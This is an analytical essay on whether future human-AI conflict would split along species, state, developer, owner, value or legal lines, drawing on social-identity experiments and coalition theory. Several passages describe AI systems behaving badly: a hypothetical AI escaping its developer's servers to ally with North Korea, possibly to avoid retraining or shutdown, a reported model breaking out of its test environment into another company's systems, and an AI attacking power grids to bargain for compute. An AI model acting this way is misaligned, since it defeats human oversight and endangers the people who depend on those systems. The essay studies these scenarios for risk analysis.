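# Which group boundaries would structure conflict between humans and advanced AI

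## What it means for a conflict to follow a group boundary

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often consider a serious conflict between people and advanced AI systems, meaning systems that can pursue goals for long periods with little supervision and that match or outdo people at most mental work. The familiar picture has all of humanity on one side and the machines on the other, but two countries might also fight each other, each with AI systems in its service, or a group of AIs might join some people against other people and other AIs. The division affects whom anyone should expect to have as an ally. If all humans are on one side and all AIs on the other, every AI system in a country's army or power grid is a potential enemy and every foreign government a potential friend. Under other divisions, a country's own AI systems may be its best defence against someone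 else's.

The species boundary separates all humans from all AI systems. The term is shorthand, since AI is not a biological species. A conflict has mixed sides when each camp contains both humans and AIs.

### Conflict, category and coalition

Conflict ranges from political contest (elections, lobbying, lawsuits) through coercion, such as blackmail, sabotage or cutting off an opponent's money, to open violence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the word for any case in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate although others want them to compete, as in a market.

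Scholars of war define conflict more narrowly. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records a state-based armed conflict only when two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force over a stated disagreement about government or territory, and at least 25 people die in the fighting within a calendar year. It classes the conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 such deaths in a year. UCDP defines an opposition organisation as a "group of people", so on a literal reading, an AI fighting a government without human helpers would not count as an opponent.

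The boundary that matters may change along this range. A country could be bitterly divided over how to regulate AI and still unite against a foreign attack.

A category is a set of agents who share a feature, such as left-handed people or speakers of Hungarian, whether or not they act together. Agents who act together against others form a coalition, whatever else they have in common. In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Brubaker criticises people for confusing the two when they talk about "the Serbs" or "the Kurds" as if each were a single actor with a common purpose. A group in the full sense needs members who recognise and communicate with one another, some feeling of solidarity and a capacity for concerted action. A category is at most a potential basis for such a group. Brubaker argues that organisations claiming to act for a whole population, such as states, militias, parties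 and armed gangs, do most of the fighting in so-called ethnic conflicts, with exceptions such as riots. "Humans" and "AIs" are categories in this sense, and neither has a government or an army of its own.

In 1914, the shared category of worker failed to produce the coalition that leaders of the German labour movement had called for. The Social Democratic Party had long preached class struggle, and its leadership called for anti-war protests just before the First World War. Yet on 3 August a clear majority of the party's members of parliament decided to approve loans to fund the war, and the next day they voted for them unanimously. 1914-1918-online's *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)* traces the decision to a belief that the war against Tsarist Russia was defensive, the party's tradition of supporting national defence, and hopes of political gains that the state had long denied it.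 The party dropped the class struggle in favour of a domestic truce, and German workers went to fight workers from other countries.

An agent can also fight for a side it feels no attachment to. An agent's in-group is the group it counts itself part of, and an out-group is one it counts itself outside. Many conscripts do not see the side they fight for as their in-group and would go home if they could. Some defect, which means leaving one's coalition for its opponent. Other agents pass, which means getting people to take them for members of a group they do not belong to, often to share its gains. For example, an AI might pose as a human customer to open a bank account.

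A conflict follows a group boundary to the extent that knowing an agent's category helps predict its side. Suppose 100 humans and 100 AIs take part in a fight. If 95 of the humans are on one side and 95 of the AIs are on the other, the conflict follows the species boundary despite the ten exceptions. If each side has 50 humans and 50 AIs, knowing that a fighter is human does not help predict its side. Species is then a cross-cutting division, meaning that the members of each category are spread across both sides of another division. This comparison counts only those who take part in the conflict, and most members of a category usually do not.

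### Alliance, quarrel and harm

A phrase like "a war between humans and AI" can mean that humans and AIs are the opposing coalitions, that the war is about AI, or that AIs are killing humans. UCDP records the counterparts of these separately for human wars. It lists the parties, distinguishing primary parties, who first stated the disagreement, from secondary parties, who send troops to support them. It also codes what the disagreement is about and counts the dead, including civilians killed in crossfire. It records the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised group in a separate category, "one-sided violence", which doesn't require an opposing army.

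In a war where each side included both humans and AIs, most of the victims could still be human, even though humans as a group were not a side. If two states used AI systems to fly drones and attack each other's hospitals and water supplies, people would die in large numbers. An AI system that lost a data centre would lose some hardware, but it would carry on if copies of it were running elsewhere. Someone who looked only at the casualty figures might conclude that AIs had made war on humanity, although every AI in the war had human allies. Brubaker makes the same point about ethnic violence, arguing that a whole population can be the target of organised action much more easily than it can carry out such action.

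The subject of a conflict is just as loosely tied to who sides with whom. Two countries might go to war over whether AI systems may own property, with people and AIs in both armies. They might also fight over an island, with AIs on both sides that have no stake in who owns it. Participants also have reasons to misdescribe what they are fighting about. Brubaker notes that talk of ethnic struggle sometimes hides the interests of a clan or a clique. Similarly, a government losing an ordinary war against a better-equipped rival would have an obvious motive to call it a war between machines and humanity.

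### Models, instances and misalignment

A model is a trained AI system, and an instance is one running copy of it. Training a model costs far more than copying it, so a developer can spread the training cost over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues point out. A lineage is a family of models descended from shared training or from one another's outputs. Human conflict has no close parallel to an army of copies, and it is a separate question whether a million instances count as one agent or a million.

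An AI is misaligned with a person or group when its aims conflict with theirs. An AI that faithfully serves one government is therefore misaligned with that government's enemies. People who call an AI "misaligned" without saying with whom usually mean that it is misaligned with its developer or with humanity as a whole. A war involving AIs can occur even if all of them obey. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each AI with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

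### The candidate boundaries

The species boundary has at least six rivals.

- Species: all humans face all AIs, no matter who built the AIs or gives them orders.
- State: the people, companies and AI systems of one country face those of another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely.
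- Developer or model lineage: AIs from one company, or from one family of models, hold together against the rest.
- Owner or controller: an AI sides with whoever holds its passwords and the machines it runs on, and changes sides when they change hands.
- Values: agents join those who want the same outcomes, human or not. The AI researcher Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, regards a general preference for human values over AI values as largely arbitrary, given how much humans disagree among themselves.
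- Attitude to AI: people who welcome powerful AI oppose people who want to stop it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes a "tribal battle" between such factions as already beginning.
- Legal status: those whom the law treats as persons, able to own property and go to court, face those whom it treats as things. Barnett would bring AIs into the legal system even where their values differ from those of humans, which would take this line away from the species boundary.

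### One dominant AI or several

How many group boundaries a conflict could follow depends on how many powerful AIs exist. In a unipolar world, one AI or one controller of AIs dominates, while a multipolar world has several of comparable strength.

If two states and two AIs each act as a unit and must all join one of two opposing sides, there are seven ways to divide them. One division follows the species boundary, with the states on one side and the AIs on the other. Two pair each state with an AI, and the other four set a single state or AI against the other three. We can't infer from this count which division is likely, but it shows that an argument for the species boundary must explain why the AIs would side with each other when each could have sided with a state, and why the states would side with each other when each could have sided with an AI.

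With only one AI, three divisions remain. The two states can unite against it, or it can side with either state against the other. Mixed sides in the strict sense, with an AI in each camp, are no longer possible unless the AI's own instances split. The question of whether AIs would favour one another no longer arises either. The remaining questions are whether the humans unite and whether some of them help the AI. These matter even if the AI is far stronger than any state, because it may at first need people to run factories or to leave it switched on.

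People can also create a unipolar world. In a takeover, AIs or a small group of people using them seize lasting control over society against the will of most people. If a general with an obedient AI army seizes a country, there are humans on both sides of the conflict from the start.

### An AI that escapes and finds an ally

Group boundaries often coincide. A Chinese company's AI and an American company's AI differ in state, developer and owner, so if they fought, it would be hard to tell which difference had determined the sides. Cases where the boundaries don't coincide are more informative. One came up in a forum exchange between Barnett, who expects future conflicts to set AIs against AIs with humans on each side, and another commenter. In that example, an AI escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts a partly similar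 escape that came to light in July 2026. An OpenAI model under test got out of its testing environment and broke into another company's systems, though no state took part.

If conflict follows the species boundary, this alliance between North Korea and the AI should not last. The North Korean leadership would come to see that it has more in common with Washington than with the AI, or the AI would abandon North Korea as soon as it could manage alone. If conflict follows the state boundary, the episode looks almost ordinary. The AI is like a valuable specialist who has defected, and American AI systems now face a North Korean one.

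Someone who puts control first would ask who controls the AI's hardware. An AI confined to a data centre near Pyongyang depends on its hosts for electricity and may be closer to a possession than an ally, whereas one with copies hidden in a dozen countries can bargain. Someone who puts lineage first would look at the other copies of the same model, many of which the company is presumably still running. If those copies keep working for the company, the lineage is split across the conflict, but if they start helping the escaped instance, the company has an opponent inside its own data centres.

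An AI that leaves its developer for North Korea may share few of that state's values. It may only want to avoid being retrained or shut down, in which case a better offer could win it back. Attitudes to AI would divide the American public, and some people might think the AI was right to leave. The law also matters, because an AI without legal standing has no lawful way to quit its developer, which makes a state that offers shelter more attractive to it.

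It is also unclear what the conflict is about. If the main cause is North Korea's long-standing dispute with the United States, the AI resembles what UCDP calls a secondary party, a supporter in someone else's war. If the main cause is the AI's wish to be free of its developer, North Korea is the supporter. AI risks are usually divided into misuse, where people do harm with AI, and misalignment, where the AI does harm on its own account, but this division is little help here. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that once AIs act as agents, the two look much the same after the first step, because misusing an agent largely consists of telling it to act autonomously. The commenter who proposed the case saw it as a technical failure, because a company able to build AIs with reliably loyal aims would not have lost this one. Barnett asked how anyone could tell whether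 the problem was technical or political, since an AI aligned with North Korea is still aligned with somebody.

The case as described fits several of these readings. They would be much easier to distinguish if we also knew how the instances still on the company's servers respond when the escaped one asks for their help, and how the state and the AI treat each other once they no longer share an enemy.

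## How people come to see a category as their side

If an AI escaped from an American company and allied with North Korea, as in the example above, Americans could regard it as a machine that had turned on humans or as a North Korean asset. Each description suggests different allies. Social psychologists have studied how people settle on such descriptions, first with human groups and more recently with robots and AI systems. Their experiments give some idea of which categories people readily act on and what makes one category displace another, but they mostly measure small favours between strangers, so we can't use them to predict who would fight whom.

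### Favouring a group with no history

Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel looked for the least it takes to make people favour their own group. He planned to start with meaningless groups and add features until favouritism appeared. The first participants were 64 schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. In one version, which Hornsey (2008) describes in *Social identity theory*, participants estimated how many dots were on a page. The experimenters then told them they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", but had assigned these labels at random.

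Each participant then repeatedly divided money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He never awarded anything to himself. He chose from matrices, which are rows of paired payments. One row might run from 7 points for a member of his own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 points each, to 19 and 25. Choosing 19 and 25 gives the in-group member the most and produces the largest total. Choosing 13 each is fair. Choosing 7 and 1 gives the in-group member 12 points fewer than the best available option, but puts him furthest ahead of the other boy.

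Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report a series of studies in which being placed in a group was enough to make both children and adults favour it immediately. Fairness also influenced many choices, but when participants had to choose between a larger amount for their own group and a larger lead over the out-group, the lead mattered more to them. The result held even when the experimenters openly assigned people to groups at random.

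Critics objected that the participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted, since the booklets mentioned hardly anything except group membership. Tajfel and Turner reply that only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis, and that even these participants did not always act on it. They add that if a hint is enough to set off competition, rather than cooperation or an even split, we still need to explain why competition is so easy to set off. That seems right, but people in a real conflict know much more about one another than a code number and a group, and we can't tell from the experiments how much favouritism would remain if participants had that extra information.

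Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, used a dot-estimation task to test whether people favour an AI that agrees with them as they would a person. The 500 participants judged whether a display held more or fewer dots than a stated number, then allocated resources to a person or an AI that had supposedly given the same answer or a different one. Participants gave more to partners who agreed with them, even though nobody had been assigned to a group. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 12 (full favouritism towards those who agree), average scores with AI partners ranged from 1.3 to 3.5, depending on which strategies the researchers compared. Scores with human partners were almost the same, with an estimated difference of 0.05 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.61).

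Zhuang and colleagues had predicted more discrimination against the AI, but how participants treated a partner depended on whether they agreed about the dots, not on whether the partner was human. However, participants knew very little about their partner, and it is unclear what an AI would do with money.

Tajfel and Turner explained the minimal-group results with social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they feel they belong to. They can therefore raise their own standing by putting their group ahead of another, and in the experiments they could do that only with money. In this theory, such rivalry arises only if people see the membership as part of who they are, the situation offers something to compare, and the other group seems worth comparing with.

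An AI that argues, writes and competes with people for jobs is a more plausible rival than a household appliance. In one of Turner's experiments, 144 male students worked in small groups, and on some measures they were more biased against groups similar to their own than against dissimilar ones. People might therefore feel more rivalry with AIs as AIs become more like them. Social identity theory also leaves room for deference. Tajfel and Turner note that members of low-status groups have often thought well of higher-status groups when they accepted the ranking. People whom AIs outperform might likewise accept a lower status and think well of AIs.

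Tajfel and Turner expect people to act more as group members and less as individuals when they believe that moving to the other group is impossible or nearly so. A human can't become an AI, which favours a boundary between humans and AIs, but soldiers in a war can't easily change armies either, so the same belief could also favour a boundary between armies.

The theory describes human minds, and an AI may have no self-esteem to protect. Researchers have begun running minimal-group tests on AI models, as in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026).

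### Which of several categories people use

Everyone belongs to many categories at once. Turner and colleagues developed self-categorization theory to explain why people act on one and not another. Things look like a group when they differ less from one another than from everything else in view (1cademy, *Comparative Fit of Self-Categories (Metacontrast)*). The theory's central measure is the meta-contrast ratio, which is the average difference between a set's members and outsiders, divided by the average difference among the members. The higher the ratio, the more readily an observer sees the set as a group.

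Suppose two humans, Anna and Boris, work for rival governments, and each has an AI that serves their own government. An observer rates how much each pair among the four differs in bodily nature, on a scale from 1 to 9. The two humans differ by 1, as do the two AIs, and each human differs from each AI by 9. A pair's ratio is its members' average difference from the other two, divided by their difference from each other. For the two humans, this is 9/1, or 9. For Anna and her AI, the differences from the other two are 1, 9, 9 and 1, which average 5, so the ratio is 5/9, or about 0.56. An observer who compares bodies will therefore group the four into humans and AIs rather than by government.

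If the observer looks at aims instead, Anna differs from her AI by 1 and from Boris and his AI by 9. This reverses the two ratios, so the observer sees two teams, each made up of a person and their AI. An observer who considers both features can take a weighted average of them.

| What the observer compares | Ratio for the two humans | Ratio for Anna and her AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily nature only | 9 | 0.56 |
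| Three-quarters bodily nature, one-quarter aims | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| Both equally | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Aims only | 0.56 | 9 |

How much the two governments disagree also matters. If their aims differed by only 3 points and the observer weighed both features equally, the humans' ratio would rise to 2.75, and the ratio for Anna and her AI would fall to 0.8. The species boundary would then be more prominent, though a bitter dispute between the governments could obscure it.

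These numbers are invented, and we can use the ratio to identify a category only once we know what the observer is comparing. In a conflict over AI, people may disagree about what to compare. The theory partly addresses this by adding that people more readily apply categories they use often or care about, and that a category fits better when its members behave as the observer expects. If Anna's AI and Boris's AI both began to disobey orders, both governments would have reason to think of them as AIs again. If the two were copies of one model, they might also differ less from each other than Anna does from Boris, which would make the AIs look more like a group than the humans do.

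*Face the Difference* reports seven studies, with 1,234 participants, in which researchers changed the ratio by varying how much faces differed in features related to race and gender. When the researchers crossed race with gender, participants sorted the faces more by the category with the higher ratio and less by the other. When the researchers tested race or gender alone, participants sorted by that category whatever the ratio. Similarly, people who consider only the species difference may sort by it even if they have a lot in common with the AIs.

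People define themselves more broadly when they compare themselves with a wider range of others, according to Haslam and Turner (1992), cited in 1cademy's *Metacontrast on identification level*. A Swede and a Norwegian who notice their differences at home may both feel Scandinavian in Brazil. Similarly, comparing themselves with AIs could lead people to identify as human.

### Whether alliances can override a visible difference

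A visible difference between people may not indicate who is allied with whom. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides studied race as an example in "Can race be erased?" (2001). Earlier research suggested that people automatically register a stranger's race, sex and age. Psychologists often measure this with a memory test, in which participants see photographs of speakers, each paired with a statement, and later try to recall who said what. Their mistakes show how they sorted the speakers. Someone who confuses black speakers with one another more often than with white speakers has sorted them by race.

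Kurzban and colleagues showed participants two rival groups that each had black and white members, so race did not predict who was on which side. According to *Can race really be erased?*, participants sorted people by race much less when they had cues to the alliances. Kurzban and colleagues concluded that sorting by race is a by-product of keeping track of alliances, and that people notice race as long as it helps them guess who will side with whom.

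The evidence for this effect is mixed. The 2001 paper included a successful replication, but Johnson and Cesario later failed to replicate the result, although they saw a trend in the expected direction. *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* reports clearer results from a related design. The speakers belonged to different charity groups and wore identical grey shirts, so participants could tell the alliances apart only by what the speakers said. Sorting by race fell by almost half for male speakers and disappeared for female ones. Sorting by sex did not weaken in this way.

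If the difference between humans and AIs works like race, people should come to pay less attention to it in a conflict where both sides visibly include humans and AIs, because it wouldn't predict who is on which side. People will go on using it if AIs have mostly acted together against them. But the difference might work more like sex, which people kept noticing even when it didn't predict alliances. They may have other reasons to keep track of who is an AI, such as judging how fast an opponent can act or whether it can die. An experiment with human and AI speakers in two rival teams would help settle whether the difference works more like race or sex.

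People also often can't tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. An AI that sends emails may pass as human, and people may then classify it by language, employer or apparent nationality instead. *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent in a Robot's Ethnic Identity* reports Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's finding that national origin affects how people classify even robots, whose bodies show that they aren't human.

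### Robots and AIs as teammates

Some experiments test whether people favor their team or their species when the two conflict. Marlena Fraune and colleagues had people compete in teams of humans and robots and decide which players would get unpleasant blasts of noise. As Fraune (2020) recounts in *Our Robots, Our Team*, participants gave "painful" blasts to humans on the other team to spare robots on their own, and a repeat in the United States found the same result. Participants still preferred human teammates to robot teammates, but they treated human and robot opponents alike. In one of the experiments, with 102 participants, people favored both teammates and humans, but they favored teammates more strongly.

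The robots in the earlier experiments had little more than a head and a pair of eyes, so people did not need to mistake them for humans to side with them. In Fraune's 2020 study of 81 participants, treatment of humanlike robots followed the pattern for humans more closely than treatment of more machine-like robots did.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the teams. When people have to find their own allies, being labelled as AI is a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. In each round, any two players could agree on how to split 12 points and leave the third with nothing, or all three could reach a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but humans made every decision. Players did not know their own label.

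In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human (72.5 pence against 87.9). The standardised difference was 0.44, close to what psychologists usually call medium-sized. Players labelled AI were part of the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for players labelled human. Worse terms within agreements accounted for about 71% of the earnings gap, and exclusion from agreements accounted for the rest. In contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same game, women earned less than men mainly because the other players left them out.

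Players in the game were also far from treating species as the line between sides. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind and made a deal with only one, 63% of these deals were with the human. If species had been decisive, the figure would have been close to 100%. For players labelled AI, 53% of such deals were with the human opponent, which is compatible with no preference. The gap in earnings was nearly twice as large when two of the three players seemed human as when two seemed to be AIs. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

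Godazgar and colleagues told some groups of players that the AIs were acting on behalf of humans. This barely changed the gap, which was 14.8 pence, compared with 16.0 when the AIs were described as independent. However, the experiment could not rule out a modest effect. If the result carries over to conflicts, sending an AI to negotiate an alliance may get a human a worse deal.

The label "AI" may matter less when nobody can tell who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people decided how much to contribute to their group and saw only anonymous totals. Their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether one member was labelled an AI. Participants described this member as trustworthy and fair, but more as a tool than as a teammate. Someone who thinks of AIs as tools will not count them as part of any side, and may describe a war with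 AIs in both armies as a war among humans.

People also vary widely in their moral bias against AI, as measured by a questionnaire introduced in *Substratism*. Their scores are at most weakly related to other prejudices, but they predict whether people put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and charitable donations. The species boundary may therefore matter a great deal to some people and very little to others, which would give political movements both for and against AI potential supporters.

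### When a common enemy unites people

Muzafer Sherif's studies in boys' holiday camps are the classic evidence on how groups become enemies and how they stop being enemies. Sherif split the boys into groups and arranged contests that only one group could win. Hostility followed, even between boys who had been friends before the split. Tajfel and Turner think it hardly possible that any of the boys would have decided to change sides. The groups began to cooperate when they faced problems that neither could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply. These problems gave the groups shared aims, which Sherif called superordinate goals.

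An AI that threatened all humans might create goals of this kind, and even thinking about AIs might make people feel closer to one another. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested a version of this idea in six studies with more than 3,000 participants. They expected that thinking about robot workers would make differences of race and religion seem smaller.

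In one study, 323 people read either that robots were taking over jobs or that they were just a fad. Those who read about the spread of robots expressed slightly less prejudice, with standardised differences of about 0.2. In another, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants and members of other out-groups as doctors, political leaders or their children's spouses. Participants who also rated a robot scored the humans almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who did not. A further 729 people handed out bonuses in an imaginary community. On average, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers when everyone in the community was human, and $1.29 less when it included robots. The change for Asian workers was not statistically significant. The average standardised effect across the studies was small, at 0.26.

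Jackson and colleagues also measured closeness to humanity directly, by asking participants which of 12 kinds of people, such as Muslims or immigrants, they grouped themselves with. Participants who had first written a short essay about the growing robot workforce chose about one more group than those who had written about something else, but their overall prejudice was no lower. In the last study, with 607 people, both closeness to humanity and acceptance of out-groups rose.

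Some of these results have simpler explanations than a feeling of human unity. A humanoid robot is such an odd choice of son-in-law that participants may rate any human more favorably by comparison. The instructions in the last study asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to telling them what the researchers hoped to find. No direct replication seems to have been published. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* reports that people who use AI more identify more strongly with humankind, but this correlation may reflect other differences between heavy and light users.

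According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people who saw robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, were more likely to support inhumane practices at work, such as replacing employees' meals with shakes. When the robots instead had extreme abilities unlike those of humans, people saw real humans as more human. This fits the meta-contrast ratio, because robots that resemble people reduce the difference between insiders and outsiders. It fits less well with the idea that similar groups are the fiercest rivals. Perhaps similarity makes a boundary harder to notice but intensifies competition across it once people do.

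Outside the laboratory, automation may divide people. Jackson and colleagues found that among 37 countries, prejudice had increased more in those that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because of rising unemployment. They suggest that people unite when they see robots as a distinct group, such as humanoid workers in a factory. People who experience automation only as a loss of jobs may blame immigrants, especially if they don't know that machines replaced them.

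A common enemy can also unite people along one line while dividing them along another, as happened to the German workers of 1914. An AI that attacked the power grids of two rival countries could unite the countries or divide them further. If neither could restore its electricity without the other's engineers and spare parts, they would be in much the same position as the boys without water. But if the AI attacked only one country, the other might welcome the advantage. The AI could offer to spare one country in return for computing power, and the offer would be more tempting the more that country feared its rival. If neither government knew where the attacks came from, each would probably suspect the other.

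## How size and the cost of changing sides decide which boundary matters

A government might give an AI computing power in return for a promise to leave its electricity grid alone because it expects to benefit from the deal, not because it feels any kinship with the AI. Some political scientists and economists explain human conflicts in the same way. In their theories, people side with others of the same language, region or skin colour when this gets them a larger share of something valuable, such as land or government jobs, whether or not they feel attached to the group. Which boundary people divide along depends on how large each group is and how hard it is for a loser to join the winners.

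### Winning with as few allies as possible

Suppose an assembly of 101 members has to divide a fixed sum, and any 51 of them can vote to keep all of it. A coalition of 51 takes as much as a coalition of 80 would, and each member gets more. In 1962 the American political scientist William Riker generalised this as the size principle, which holds that people build coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, lists the conditions under which Riker expected this. One side's gains must equal the other's losses (a zero-sum game), members must be able to pay one another for support, and everyone must be rational and fully informed.

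Under these conditions a coalition of everyone is worthless, because it has nobody to take anything from. Riker thought American history after the War of 1812 supported this. The Federalist Party all but disappeared, and nearly every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. On Riker's reading, Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, expelled some of these nominal supporters and confronted others, which left a smaller party that could satisfy its members. An alliance of all humans would face a similar problem if it were much stronger than the AIs it opposed. Some governments could gain more by dropping others, and perhaps by replacing them with a few AIs.

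Poor information makes coalitions larger. In one of Riker's examples, two blocs of 48 compete for five uncommitted members, and each bloc needs three of them. A bloc that can't tell who will accept makes offers to four or five, and may end up with more supporters than it needs. Governments facing an escaped AI would have the same difficulty, because they could only guess at its strength. They would want spare allies, which could be other AIs as easily as other governments.

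Robert Butterworth objected in 1971 that a member facing expulsion can pay to stay. Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* works through his example, a zero-sum game with five players. A coalition of four wins 20, or 5 each. A coalition of three wins 30, or 10 each, and the other two players lose 15 each. The three would gain 5 each by expelling the fourth, but the fourth would be 20 worse off, so it might offer each of the others 6 to stay. The three would then have 11 each and the fourth would have −13, which is better than −15.

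Riker replied that this gives three players 33 when the rules allow them only 30. McKelvey and Smith later defended the size principle by requiring that no part of a coalition could do better alone. The bribe fails this test, because the fourth player and any two of the others get only 9 between them but could win 30 as a coalition of three. The example still shows something Riker had neglected, that anyone who expects to do very badly outside a coalition will accept poor terms inside it. Humans whom a winning coalition no longer needed might therefore still secure a place in it, if they had anything to offer.

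Excluding a group from power can also be dangerous if that group can do serious damage. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), in *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, used the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence to see who shared in government. They found surprisingly large ruling coalitions, in which ethnic groups held posts, even in the most powerful ministries, roughly in proportion to their share of the population. They attribute this mainly to rulers' fear of revolution by outsiders and coups by insiders. Humans would have a similar reason to share power with AIs that run a country's hospitals, as would AIs with the engineers who keep their data centres going.

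### The same two peoples on either side of a border

Size may also explain why people fight over one of their differences and ignore the rest. The border between Zambia and Malawi follows a line that the British South Africa Company drew in 1891 for administrative purposes. It divides the lands of the Chewas and the Tumbukas. Posner (2004), in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, treats this as a natural experiment because the two peoples live alongside each other in both countries.

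In 2001 Posner's team interviewed 180 people in two Chewa villages and two Tumbuka villages. Each pair had one village in Zambia and one across the border in Malawi, no more than 15 kilometres apart. People in both countries named the same differences between the two groups, such as language, dances and bride price (seven cows for Tumbuka parents, a chicken for Chewa parents). Those who named any difference listed 1.66 on average in Zambia and 1.70 in Malawi. But people in the two countries disagreed about how much the differences mattered.

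| | Zambia | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Chewa share of the population | 7% | 28% |
| Tumbuka share of the population | 4% | 12% |
| Say their neighbours would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group | 21% | 61% |
| Would not vote for such a candidate themselves | 24% | 45% |
| Would not marry someone from the other group | 24% | 55% |
| Say that people frown on such marriages | 6% | 38% |

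In both countries, Posner argues, the national government controls most of what politicians can hand out, including jobs, roads and clinics, and a politician needs a large following to get hold of these. In Malawi the Chewas and the Tumbukas are each large enough to be worth mobilising, and a politician who mobilises one sets it against the other. In Zambia neither group is large enough, so politicians appeal to both as "Easterners", a category that includes some smaller peoples and makes up just over 20% of the population. In Zambia's 1991 election, President Kenneth Kaunda lost badly overall but won 75% of the vote in two mainly Chewa districts and 81% in two mainly Tumbuka ones. In Malawi's 1994 election, Chewas and Tumbukas backed different parties, and few voted for the other group's party.

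Missionary schooling gave Tumbukas an advantage in getting government jobs, which Chewas resented, but it doesn't explain the contrast, because the same missions worked on both sides of the border and left similar gaps in education. The influence of individual leaders is harder to rule out. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi for 30 years, favoured Chewas and discriminated against Tumbukas, while Kaunda preached national unity. Posner answers that a leader's character may explain how much he exploits ethnic divisions, but not why he picks a particular one. That is fair, but with only two countries we can't separate the effect of group size from everything else that differs between them. The article also gives no exact threshold for group size, though in this comparison 12% is enough to matter and 7% is not.

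Leaders can also change the size of a group. Banda toured other parts of Malawi telling people that they were really Chewas, and made non-Chewas adopt the Chewa language, until the official figures put Chewas at more than half the population. The Tumbuka identity was also partly an invention. Early in the twentieth century, mission-educated intellectuals promoted it to unite several northern peoples and give them more influence with the colonial government. If politicians can enlarge a group because a large group is useful, its size is partly a result of the political struggle and can't fully explain that struggle. Someone who wanted to lead a human or AI coalition would have the same reason to tell hesitant members that they really belonged to it.

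Applied to AI, Posner's argument explains why the species boundary plays so little part in ordinary politics. Nearly every voter is human, so a politician who appeals to voters as humans gains nothing over a human opponent. That appeal becomes useful only once AIs hold enough votes, money or weapons that excluding them would leave noticeably more for everyone else. An AI with little power of its own would likewise want to join a larger group, which might be a league of AIs or a region, company or country with a large human population. Posner's evidence suggests that small groups merge, but it doesn't show which group an AI would join.

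Followers may not accept an alliance their leaders make. In 1999 the main Chewa and Tumbuka parties in Malawi agreed on a single presidential candidate, but in the parliamentary vote held at the same time, most Chewas and Tumbukas still voted for their own party. Similarly, a pact between a government and an AI could leave the country's citizens as hostile to AIs as before.

### Keeping the losers out

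A group that wins control of a country's wealth has to stop the losers from claiming a share. Fearon's *Why Ethnic Politics and “Pork” Tend to Go Together* (1999) argues that coalitions that benefit from staying small need a way to tell winners from losers, and that ancestry is convenient because people can't easily choose or change it. *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict* (Caselli and Coleman, 2013) turns this idea into a mathematical model.

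The basic model has two groups, one stronger than the other, and a resource such as mineral income. The stronger group decides whether to share the resource equally with everyone or to seize it. Seizing it destroys part of everyone's income. After a seizure, each member of the weaker group decides whether to pass as a member of the stronger one. Passing has drawbacks, which may include moving away, losing business contacts, buying forged papers and giving up an identity one cares about. Everyone in the stronger group, including those who passed, then gets an equal share. The stronger group therefore seizes the resource only if it expects few enough people to pass.

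Suppose 100 people have 100 units to divide, so in peace each gets 1. If 40 of them seize everything, each gets 2.5 units but loses 1 in the fighting, which leaves 1.5, more than in peace. But if 30 of the losers then pass as winners, 70 people share the 100 units and each gets only 1.43. After the loss from fighting, each of the original winners has 0.43, less than in peace.

The number of losers who pass into the winning group depends on the cost of passing. A loser who stays put gets nothing, so passing is worthwhile as long as a winner's share exceeds that cost. Each newcomer makes the shares smaller, so losers stop passing once a share no longer exceeds the cost.

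| Cost of passing | Losers who pass | Each winner's share | Share minus the cost of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or more | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 2.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.42 | 30 | 1.43 | 0.43 |

Peace is worth 1, so the group of 40 will fight only if passing costs more than 2. They can tolerate a few infiltrators, but ten would eliminate the gain from fighting.

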